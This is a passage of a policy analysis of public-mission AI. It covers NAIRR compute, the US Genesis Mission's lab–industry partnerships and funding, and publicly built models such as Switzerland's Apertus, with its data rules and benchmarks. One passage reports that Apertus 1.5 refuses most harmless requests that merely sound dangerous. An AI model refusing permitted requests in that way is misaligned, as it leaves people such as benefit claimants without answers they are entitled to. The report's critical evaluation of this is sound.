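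Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, 27 times the annual budget of the NSF office that funds research computing. So NAIRR cannot fully address Obernolte's worry. Nobody will use it to train a rival to the leading models, and research that depends on training at that scale will stay inside the companies.

Much public-mission AI needs far less computing power. The team in the example above could train its model once in under three days on one server with eight A100s. If NAIRR's roughly 360 new teams and courses a year shared 12 million chip-hours equally, each would get about 33,000. Because an H100 is roughly twice as fast as an A100, that is about two thirds of what the example team wanted for all 200 runs. An equal share is enough to train a specialised medical or agricultural model, adapt an open-weight language model to a new language, or test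 a commercial model for errors.

### Who gains from the chips

Public compute may also subsidise the companies that dominate the industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, raised this concern in 2021 with another institute, Data & Society, while the task force was still designing NAIRR. They argued that a research cloud licensed from the largest firms would strengthen those firms in the name of democratising AI. Sitaraman and Parek argue similarly that outsourcing in general is quick, but that contracts can entrench the biggest suppliers and leave the government with less expertise of its own.

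NAIRR does send public money to these companies. NSF paid $5.3 million to add 136 H100 chips to a San Diego machine (Bruch, 2024). That is about $39,000 per chip, including 34 Dell servers, storage and support for two years of operation. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes another case, in which NSF paid the centre to support research groups using Nvidia's own cloud. Nvidia provided the cloud, and the researchers learned to work with its products.

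The money involved is tiny, though. All 1,360 chips would cost about $53 million at the San Diego price, while Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion. The companies also contribute to NAIRR. Without NAIRR, a researcher would probably rent the same chips from the same companies at a higher price or drop the project. The subsidy objection has more force against the European gigafactories, since a single site would cost nearly $4 billion at $39,000 per chip, and much of that would go to the chipmaker.

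Sitaraman and Parek also overstate how much NAIRR depends on gifts in calling its resources "primarily donations". Of the first 35 projects, 27 ran on computers that NSF funds, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The public machines also include chips from smaller makers such as Cerebras, Graphcore and SambaNova, although most researchers will still want Nvidia chips because their software already runs on them.

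Researchers still depend on the companies' goodwill. By September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop listed the clouds of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", and all three were still paused in January 2026. Argonne warned that contributions could run out, so the companies may have given everything they had promised. But a researcher who built a project around one of those clouds would have had to move it. The companies also sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies, but applicants who want to audit a company's model using that company's donated tokens cannot.

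### What the computing has produced

The health projects are promising but still at the research stage. A team at UC San Diego is developing a model to plan brachytherapy, a treatment that places radiation inside or next to a tumour, for cervical cancer. The model uses images of the tumour and nearby organs to predict how a plan will affect healthy tissue. NSF says this can help clinics short of specialists, but does not report that any clinic has used it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*, an NSF spokesperson also credits the pilot with work on diagnostic tools for Alzheimer's disease. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas machine to model how antibodies and other proteins interact. His laboratory would probably have found computing time elsewhere, so the award is weak evidence of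 what NAIRR adds.

The ordinary machines are often unsuitable for patient records. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead a separate effort, NAIRR Secure, to find ways of working with sensitive data. A project on benefit claims would need something similar.

The example closest to a public good is in farming, where the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture is training a model on more than 134 million pictures with descriptions to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases. Neither NSF's two-year review nor Bates describes a weather forecasting project. The closest projects they describe detect wildfires and map damage to permafrost.

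Teaching may be the most certain benefit so far, because students who use modern chips in class gain something whether or not any research succeeds. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, uses a NAIRR cloud system to teach an introductory machine learning course.

Public services have a mostly marginal place in NAIRR. Michael and Middelkoop show an anonymous request from a public data website with about a million users a month, whose managers wanted OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer queries. They expected to use 50 million tokens of input a month at $5 per million and 75 million tokens of output at $15 per million, which comes to $1,375 a month, or $16,500 a year (the request gave slightly lower totals). That allows only 75 tokens of answers per user each month, perhaps three sentences. According to the request, each user makes several queries, so the true cost would probably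 be higher, though even ten times as much would be cheap for a million people. But NAIRR allocations last for a year, and after that the website would need other funding or have to switch the assistant off.

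## The case for national laboratories working with firms

A NAIRR award lasts a year, but a national laboratory can keep the same team, instruments and data for decades. That is one reason some people want these laboratories to build public-mission AI, with private firms supplying the models and many of the chips. The United States is trying this on a large scale through the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission.

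The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Several of them, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began in the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. The government owns nearly all of them, but universities, companies and non-profits run them under contract. Some have secure sites where staff can work with classified data, which a university computing centre usually cannot offer. The laboratories also have particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside scientists can apply to use. The department's Office of Science supports over 22,000 researchers at the laboratories and more than 300 other institutions, according to its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*.

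The best argument for the laboratories is their data. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes how Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes and won its makers a Nobel Prize. No customer would have paid for those decades of collecting. But DeepMind needed no partnership with Brookhaven, because anyone could download the data. Formal partnerships matter more where the data cannot be made public, as with the eight decades of nuclear research records that the Department of Energy now wants to digitise.

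### From an order to the first awards

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to build a single platform joining federal datasets, computers and AI models, and to use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that plan and carry out experiments. The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order provided no funding. As Lockwood points out, it told the energy secretary to identify computers that the government and its partners already had, not to buy new ones.

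In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes them as "interested in collaborating" and gives no dollar amounts. It says anything they make for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", so it should not depend on one maker's chips. The wording of the memorandums can differ between partners. Radical AI, a start-up that runs a robotic laboratory, told FedScoop that it "went back and forth" with the department over its text (*Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*).

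A memorandum of this kind normally records an intention, and a later contract sets out the binding duties. For joint research at a federal laboratory, that contract is often a cooperative research and development agreement. Under such an agreement, the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay the partner, and the two sides can keep results confidential for up to five years.

A consortium followed in February 2026 to match laboratories with companies, help them respond to funding calls and run working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. RTI International, a non-profit research organisation, administers it through a unit called TechWerx. According to IFP, the department expects members to contribute computing power, AI tokens, expertise or other support in return for access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure.

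The Department of Energy also published 26 "challenges", from fusion energy to running the power grid, and in March it offered $293 million for teams to work on them. According to its slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a small team in Phase I gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves one research task, and must measure the improvement. After about six months the department decides whether the team may compete for Phase II, which pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. Lockwood adds that proposals essentially had to include an industry partner, which had to sign a legally binding letter of commitment. A firm that joined a proposal therefore made a stronger commitment than one that had only signed a memorandum.

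The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals. In July it chose 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, uses AI to speed up nuclear plant construction and cut the plants' running costs. In October the department made twelve Phase II awards worth $159 million.

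### What the $800 million consists of

When it announced the first projects, the department also said that consortium members had committed more than $800 million. The Department of Energy (2026) lists the contributions as computing time and credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, but gives no amount for any of them. AIP (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, gives a figure for one company, Google, which pledged $40 million, all in AI tokens and cloud credits. That is at most 5 percent of the total, and the make-up of the other $760 million or so is unclear.

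Credits are usually worth less than their face value. At the discount that federal agencies already get from OpenAI, $40 million of tokens at list price might save a laboratory only $20 million, and they would save it nothing if it would not otherwise have bought them. The laboratory also cannot use the tokens to pay a technician to clean a dataset.

The public funding figures are also confusing. AIP puts the department's own contribution to the 278 projects at just over $250 million. Without the $60 million nuclear project, that leaves an average of roughly $700,000, which fits the Phase I limits. Skinner (2026) reports that the projects will share up to $5 billion, or about $18 million each, which cannot be right because most of them are small Phase I awards. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes the $5 billion as the total that federal agencies have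 committed to the mission.

| Money | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Law of July 2025 | $265 million | New money from Congress, including $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons |
| Awards of December 2025 | $320 million | Partly the new money, partly programmes already planned |
| Call of March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly existing research budgets |
| Partner commitments of July 2026 | Over $800 million | Credits, model access, expertise and some cash |
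| Request for new AI machines in 2027 | $1.2 billion | Money Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would double-count. Lockwood argues that the department has relabelled its budget instead of increasing it, and that the $293 million came out of other offices' research funds. Other accounts mostly support this. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, found that some of the December awards came from competitions that opened in 2024, before the mission existed. IFP reports that most of the funding comes from the department's regular annual budget.

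Meanwhile, the White House's 2027 request would cut the Office of Science's budget by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, to $7.14 billion. The cut is larger than all the partner commitments combined, and it would recur every year. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the division for biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent. The department would stop funding research on atmospheric systems and close a network of instruments that collects data on clouds and radiation. A public body that wanted better weather forecasts for farmers would want to keep both the research and the instruments.

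The same request adds $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing. That would raise the total for all the offices under Darío Gil, the energy official who directs the mission, slightly to $8.38 billion (House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*), so the request would in effect move money from research to machines.

Congress has resisted so far, so the worst cuts are still proposals. For 2026 it gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion, $1.3 billion more than the White House wanted, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The House bill for 2027 would raise that to $8.525 billion, with more for AI, but IFP says the House has signalled that it will leave out the $1.2 billion. The House committee also wants more detail on what the mission will cost (AGU, 2026). When the overall budget barely grows, though,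 extra money for Genesis has to come from other science, and in November Gil was still rejecting reports that his office had diverted research funds (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Gil told Axios that the mission needs larger appropriations and its own law to last (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

### Three machines that firms share

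The $1.2 billion is mainly for three new supercomputers. Lux is at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the partner is the chipmaker AMD. Equinox and Solstice are at Argonne, near Chicago, with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Lockwood puts Lux and Equinox at about 10,000 chips each and calls both modest. Nvidia said in October 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 chips, half as many as xAI had in Memphis that year.

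The department normally pays for its large supercomputers itself and gives scientists time on them according to the merit of their proposals. Buying one this way takes years. An official told Reuters in October 2025 that under the new deals, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and the two sides would share the computing power. The department's slides from March 2026 describe the arrangement as "novel" but do not give each side's share.

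Those shares matter a great deal because they determine whether a laboratory has more AI computing than NAIRR or less. A tenth of the time on a 10,000-chip machine like Equinox is about 8.8 million chip-hours a year, nearly three quarters of what NAIRR's five modern systems could supply if they did nothing else. Half the time would be far more than NAIRR could supply. The length of the contract matters too, because a laboratory's access may end with it, while a laboratory that owns its computer can use it for as long as the machine works.

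The public also pays part of the cost of a machine that a company provides. The $1.2 billion would cover running costs and building upgrades for the three machines, and some work on quantum computing. If Congress refuses, the laboratories will have to find money for power and staff elsewhere, or perhaps give up some of their time on the machines. Even so, the deals may be the quickest way to get the chips. IFP notes that industry has invested over $100 billion in AI data centres, and suggests the department might do better to coordinate and reduce risk for others than to match that spending.

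### What the model makers supply

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly supply access to models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. This brings the model to the weapons data, which a laboratory cannot send to a commercial cloud. Anthropic offered Claude to about 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore in July 2025. That December Google offered all 17 laboratories its "AI co-scientist", a system of agents that proposes hypotheses and plans for testing them. Teams with Genesis awards can also use partners' models through the mission's platform.

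The clearest published result is about safety and came before the mission. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. The government's experts supplied signs of danger that Anthropic could not have worked out alone, and Anthropic used them to write test conversations and build the filter. In August 2025 the company reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests on artificial conversations, which are a weak guide to real ones. Nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless, so a filter that wrongly flagged even 1 percent of them would produce far more false alarms than real threats.

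The filter is still a good example of what a partnership can do, because nobody would have bought it, the government could not see the conversations, and the company lacked the expertise. The Genesis projects are too new to offer a similar result. Phase I teams that started after the July announcement would reach their six-month review around early 2027 at the soonest.

The mission may also be hard to judge as a whole. Asked how to measure success, Gil told Congress in December 2025 to look at computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability and how many scientists use them. All of these could improve without science becoming twice as productive. Some individual challenges have better targets. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, aims to build reactors twice as fast and more than halve their operating costs.

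### Who chooses the questions

Supporters want national laboratories and companies to work together because each has resources the other lacks. Companies have more chips, money and AI engineers, while the laboratories have data and instruments that companies cannot easily reproduce. Public scientists who work with company engineers also learn skills that they keep after the project ends. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that the mission's ambition is reasonable because China is matching or overtaking the United States in some areas of science.

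IFP supports the mission but warns against simply handing "funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry". Model makers have already used most of the good text on the internet, so measurements from a particle accelerator may be worth more to them than the tokens they give away. How much of this data they get depends on contract terms that outsiders may not be able to see. They also gain prestige, and laboratory staff who get used to one company's model may want to keep it when the credits run out.

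Companies' influence over the agenda is the more serious problem for public-mission AI. If a proposal needs an industry partner, the team has to find a company that cares about its question. That is easy for chip design but hard for a disease that affects only poor people, because they can't pay enough to interest a company. Universities lead most of the projects, which limits the companies' control, but they also have to find an industry partner.

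Most of the 26 challenges, including those on nuclear plants, data centres, critical minerals and microchips, already have potential customers. One of the October awards went to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, for a computer simulation of the fusion device it is building. Public money may still be justified, since cheap fusion power would benefit people far beyond the company's investors. But the company already had a strong reason to build the simulation, and IFP would prefer the department to concentrate on basic science, classified research and national coordination problems such as the grid.

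A few projects come closer to missions that markets will not pay for. A team led by the University of California San Diego is expanding a database of RNA structures fivefold, which could help scientists develop hardier crops (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)). The National Institutes of Health has added its own challenges to the Genesis Mission, including childhood cancer, a field where the small number of patients discourages companies. None of the 26 original challenges covers benefit claims or advice for small farmers. The department's job is energy and physics, so other agencies would have to take those on.

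### A CERN for AI

Some Europeans would prefer a laboratory that several countries own together. Their model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states share the cost roughly in proportion to national income and decide together what to build. CERN's founding convention of 1953 rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. The Genesis Mission, by contrast, serves one government and includes the nuclear weapons laboratories. Foreign partners join through separate deals, such as the $1 billion agreement Japan made with the department in June 2026.

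In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Commission started a pilot called RAISE in November 2025 with €107 million, whereas CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. RAISE connects existing research centres and has no large laboratory of its own. Von der Leyen has also compared the planned gigafactories to CERN, although their private investors would expect a return.

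An international AI laboratory would differ from CERN in two ways. No company competes with CERN to find new particles, but an AI laboratory would have to bid against the frontier firms for chips and engineers. An accelerator also stays useful for decades, while AI chips become outdated in a few years. The strongest reason for an international laboratory is that some benefits, such as those of weather observation, cross borders, so countries spend too little on them. A treaty that divides the cost could correct this underspending, but a partnership between one country's laboratories and its own companies would not.

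## The case for publicly built models

A ministry that buys from OpenAI, or a national laboratory that works with Anthropic, uses a model the company owns. Some people want public institutions to train a general language model themselves and let anyone use it. The economist Jeremy Nighohossian argued against this "public option", a term from the American debate over government-run health insurance.

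A publicly built model could compete with private models and push companies to improve their prices or terms, but only if people preferred it to ChatGPT. It could instead be a backup in case a supplier raised its prices or withdrew. A backup would only need to be adequate, as long as somebody kept it ready to run.

### Why a state might train its own model

The Public AI Network wants AI to be public infrastructure, like roads and electricity. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) cites the network and applies the public-goods argument to the most capable models, saying that a market will supply too few of them and restrict access too much. The argument is weakened by the fact that companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba already give away the weights of some capable models. Tan and colleagues themselves write that "the world does not lack good-enough open source and open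 weight models".

Other advocates care more about who controls AI. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss Canada's plan to spend two billion dollars on AI computing over five years. They fear that much of the money will go to American companies, which would remain subject to American law even if their data centres were in Canada. They also object to companies making sensitive decisions in private. For example, they write that before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company did so only after the shooting. They would rather have public institutions set the rules for such cases. Those rules would still be hard to write, because many people would also worry about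 a state chatbot that reports its users to the police.

In *European Public AI*, a brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) set three conditions for calling AI public. Everyone must have access to it on equal terms, it must serve public goals, including ones the market neglects, and public bodies must have real control over it. Tarkowski and Sieker argue that the European Union has concentrated on buying computing power and could end up subsidising proprietary products. They want the EU to fund a family of open foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt to particular tasks.

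Their brief is not entirely clear about how good these models need to be. It says they should be state of the art, but also that matching the strongest commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. It suggests narrowing the gap cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Somebody else would still have to build the stronger model first. Tarkowski and Sieker also acknowledge that money spent on AI is unavailable for other policies, and that the benefits of adopting AI remain unproven.

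Tan and colleagues propose the most ambitious plan. They think middle-sized countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan are wasting money by working separately, since spending $30 million on a national model is not enough to compete meaningfully with the leading laboratories. They describe the result as "publicly-funded models that are not actually being used". National laboratories have powerful supercomputers but lack product skills and risk capital, and they worry more about legal trouble than companies do.

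One proposal is a joint Public AI Company modelled on Airbus, which European governments set up to challenge the American aircraft makers. Members would share the expensive early training, then each would adapt the model to its own languages and run it in its own data centres. The members would start with four laboratories instead of twenty, and would promote existing open models at first instead of spending $2 billion on a new one.

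Airbus is an awkward precedent for public-mission AI because it sold aircraft to airlines that could pay for them. Governments supported it because American firms dominated the market, not because customers were scarce. A Public AI Company that had to win users from ChatGPT would probably serve German businesses long before bean growers who speak Gikuyu. Tan and colleagues suggest running its national branches as public utilities, with privileged access to public data and computing in exchange for putting public value ahead of short-term profit. They also want managers to follow customers' needs instead of political favour. These aims conflict whenever the people a government wants to serve are not the paying customers.

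### How Switzerland built Apertus

Apertus is the public model with the best-documented history. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them can usually do more but costs more to run. Apertus is fully open, so outsiders can download the weights, the training code and the recipe for the data.

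Federal money paid for the project, largely through computing time that CSCS granted on Alps, its supercomputer in Lugano. Alps has about 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, roughly eight times as many as NAIRR's five modern systems combined. Training the larger version took 4,096 of those chips for three months, or about 9 million chip-hours, according to *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a presentation by Schlag, one of the project's leaders.

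The team has not published a cost, but 9 million hours at the price of the San Diego chips, about $2.20 an hour, would cost roughly $20 million, excluding researchers' salaries. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute every day in 2025.

Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it in languages other than English. But the later training that taught it to hold a conversation covered only 149 languages, and Schlag says that it can converse in dozens.

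The team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after training the old models on 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The new versions can take in images and speech, and can work with four times as much text at once. The main training runs took about 2 million chip-hours, but the project received an allocation of 9 million. Experiments, tests and training in conversation account for much of the difference, so a government that budgeted only for the main runs would not have enough computing time to finish.

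Alps also serves scientists in other fields. For about two weeks another project needed the whole machine, and the Apertus team could train only at night and on weekends. While the team was collecting images from the web, its repeated requests to suspicious sites got a shared internet address blacklisted, which could have cut off researchers outside the project. The team also stopped training the large model at half the planned number of tokens to free up computing for the next version, and as a result the large model does worse than the small one on several tests involving images. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the project takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources and that not everyone agrees with the allocation.

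### Opt-outs and the Goldfish objective

The Swiss team set itself stricter data rules than most developers do. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, and in recent years many owners have changed it to refuse AI companies. The team respected those refusals, and if a site's owner had opted out by January 2025, it also removed copies of the site's pages that others had collected years before. Schlag says this reduced the English data by 8 percent and the rest by 4 percent. The loss in quality could be larger than those percentages suggest if the owners who refuse tend to publish better text.

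The rule works less well for images. Keeping only pages from sites known to allow AI crawlers would have discarded about 96 percent of one large collection of web pages with pictures, so the team removed only pages from sites known to refuse, about 2 percent. Xu and colleagues say they could not apply the owners' opt-outs to some other image collections, which no longer record the page a picture came from.

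A second safeguard, the Goldfish objective, limits how much text the model can recite. Hans and colleagues published the method in 2024. In ordinary training, a model reads a passage and tries to predict each token from the ones before it. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave the correct token a low probability, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The Goldfish objective leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

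loss = −(sum of log p over the kept tokens) ÷ (number of kept tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but training never corrects its predictions of them. If someone later prompts it to recite the passage, it has to guess each omitted token.

Suppose the program omits one token in fifty, so a 500-token article has ten gaps. If the model guesses each omitted token correctly half the time, its chance of reciting the whole article is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. The gaps have to fall in the same places in every copy of the article in the training data, or the model would learn from one copy what another left out. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method prevented word-for-word recall even of text the model had seen 128 times, without harming its performance on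 other tasks. The model can still learn facts from an article, and may be able to repeat short stretches between gaps. A reformatted copy could also have gaps in different places, which would weaken the protection.

These practices make Apertus easier to defend under the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general models to describe their training data and have a copyright policy. Schlag's slides list the model as compliant with the relevant article, but according to the technical report for version 1.5, the team publishes the documents and does not claim that they satisfy any legal obligation.

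### Does it keep up?

On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, random guessing scores 25 percent. The 2025 report gives the large Apertus 65.2 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 83.3 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Both models were about the same size as Apertus and came out in 2024, so Apertus was well behind year-old models when it was released.

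Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 against newer models in 2026. They used a different set-up, in which the old Apertus scores 70.1 percent on MMLU, so their scores are not comparable with the 2025 ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with every model's step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. The Apertus team wrote the Swiss questions itself.

| Model and parameters | Maker | MMLU | Following instructions (IFEval) | Maths (MATH-500) | Swiss questions |
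|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion | Swiss public institutions | 70.1 | 65.1 | 34.4 | 67.3 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Swiss public institutions | 76.5 | 87.8 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| EuroLLM, 22 billion | European research consortium | 69.0 | 71.2 | 43.2 | 66.3 |
| K2-V2, 70 billion | University in Abu Dhabi | 88.1 | 31.1 | 85.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Meta | 87.6 | 90.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
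| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | Alibaba | 89.5 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Google | 90.5 | 90.9 | 96.4 | 77.8 |

Version 1.5 is a large improvement, especially at following instructions. But it still gets about two and a half times as many MMLU questions wrong as Gemma 4, which has fewer than half as many parameters and is therefore cheaper to run. Gemma 4 also does better on questions about Switzerland. Anyone can download the company models in the table, and the strongest commercial models are better still.

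Schneier and Sanders put Apertus "a year or two behind" the main commercial models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, told Ibrahim that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Both estimates may understate the gap, since Meta's Llama 3.3 scores higher than Apertus 1.5 in every column despite coming out 19 months earlier, in December 2024.

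Letting the model reason before it answers narrows the gap in maths a little. With reasoning, the large Apertus solved 27.9 percent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. OLMo 3.1, a fully open model from the American non-profit Ai2, solved 80 percent with fewer than half as many parameters.

People who work with Apertus often blame its weaknesses on its data rules. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, told Ibrahim that a truly open model has to do without some data and performs worse as a result. That is probably true, but OLMo and K2-V2, which are also fully open, publish their data too and score higher on MMLU and maths. A more ordinary mistake explains some of the gap. Xu and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was probably too small for the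 large version 1.0, and they doubled it for version 1.5. A public team can correct such a mistake only if it gets the computing time to train again.

Two other weaknesses matter more for public services. The large version 1.5 answered 59.6 percent of short factual questions incorrectly, compared with 54 percent for version 1.0, and declined to answer 17.1 percent. It has also become too cautious, refusing 67.6 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, although the testers say that some of those would be reasonable to refuse. Public services can reduce factual errors by supplying the documents for the answer, as GOV.UK Chat does, but a benefit claimant who asks about a sensitive subject might still be refused an answer.

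Apertus does best on Romansh, a Swiss national language that few companies would pay to support because it has only a few tens of thousands of speakers. In a blind comparison of translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, bilingual judges gave the small Apertus 1.5 an average of 77.1 out of 100. EuroLLM got 3.5 and a small model from the French company Mistral got zero. The judges came from the Apertus team and its professional network, but favouritism is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The model did much worse on Swiss German dialects, with 34.2 for Bernese, and EuroLLM beat it on Dutch and Hindi.

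The progress on Romansh came from training aimed at the language after the main run, and a team could probably do the same with a model a company has already released. That progress is therefore good evidence for publicly funding language work but weaker evidence for training a whole model from scratch.

The speech results are also mixed. Apertus had the lowest error rate of the five models tested on Polish and Ukrainian, but its small version got about 44 words wrong for every 100 in Polish. A phone service like the one for bean growers in Kenya could not work with that many mistakes.

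The team's reply to such comparisons is that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", as Schlag said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026); the aim was to give organisations a trustworthy and transparent base to build on. That is reasonable on the team's budget, but it means giving up on a public option that competes with ChatGPT. Apertus also faces tougher competition than it might seem, because organisations can build on Gemma or Qwen for free.

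### What a public model offers that a free one does not

Schlag's presentation gives several reasons for a country to build its own models, including control over where they run. A canton can already get that control by running any open-weight model on its own computers, so that no document leaves the building. A country that trains a model from scratch also knows what went into it, which matters to researchers and to anyone with legal duties about data, and it gains people who know how to train models. A public team can also keep releasing new versions if companies stop giving theirs away. How much this matters depends on how likely companies are to stop, and a government could keep using any copy it had already downloaded.

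Apertus is not fully independent either. The team used open-weight models from other developers to judge its answers against the Swiss AI Charter, its published list of principles. A Chinese model, Qwen3-TTS, generated much of the artificial speech used to train Apertus to respond to spoken requests. Version 1.5 sometimes names another company as its developer, particularly in less common languages. Xu and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on text generated by other models.

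### Who uses Apertus

Apertus had more than four million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2026, up from 1.8 million at the end of 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can download a model many times and never deploy it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who manages the project's community, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred adapted versions.

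The clearest government example is the canton of Ticino, where Apertus translates administrative documents. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and must keep them confidential. EPFL describes the service as already running, while Ibrahim says that the canton has decided to move to Apertus. Neither says how many people use it or how many documents it has translated, so it is hard to know how much work the model saves. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy called the office's needs almost a perfect match for the model's strengths, though his company has a commercial interest in that view.

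The Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to prepare local political news and to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. Researchers have also built medical models on Apertus. The non-profit Public AI offers free online access to the model, and visitors can use the small version without logging in, according to its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

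The Zurich agency Liip has been less convinced. It runs ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, and has tested Apertus in it. Liip's Josef Kruckenberg told Ibrahim that version 1.5 gives more useful answers and more often indicates when it lacks information. But it still trails commercial models on Liip's main concern, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used Apertus for any client. ZüriCityGPT runs on OpenAI's models, and Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared Apertus with the smallest GPT-5.6 model, which the tool had switched to a week earlier. So even a cheap commercial model can be the better choice for a public question-answering service, and a model that is "a year or two behind" may be adequate for fewer purposes than Schneier and Sanders suppose.

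In one test, the model gave a wrong answer about Zurich's population, which Kruckenberg attributes partly to the search software having picked an outdated source.

A small government can afford to run Apertus. Outside engineers compressed the large version to 49 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a single chip with 96 gigabytes of memory. At the San Diego price, that chip would cost about $20,000 a year including operation, which Ticino could easily afford. One chip can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a national service would need many more.

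### SEA-LION and OpenEuroLLM

Singapore chose the cheaper route of adapting existing models. Its SEA-LION project, led by AI Singapore, adapts them to the languages of Southeast Asia, and one version starts from Apertus. Teo told Ibrahim that researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data a model learned from, and that this is possible with few models. AI Singapore benefited from Switzerland's training run without paying for it. Public goods are meant to be shared this way, but it also means each country may prefer to wait for another to pay. SEA-LION has also adapted models from other developers, so it could continue if Apertus stopped.

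The European Union is paying for training from scratch. OpenEuroLLM, a separate project from EuroLLM, started in early 2025 and will receive nearly €40 million over three years to build a family of open models in many languages. Tarkowski and Sieker call OpenEuroLLM and the national models important first steps, but not enough to produce models that can compete globally. Tan and colleagues doubt that a research consortium can work at all, because its members tend to pursue many separate research agendas when the project needs a single product strategy.

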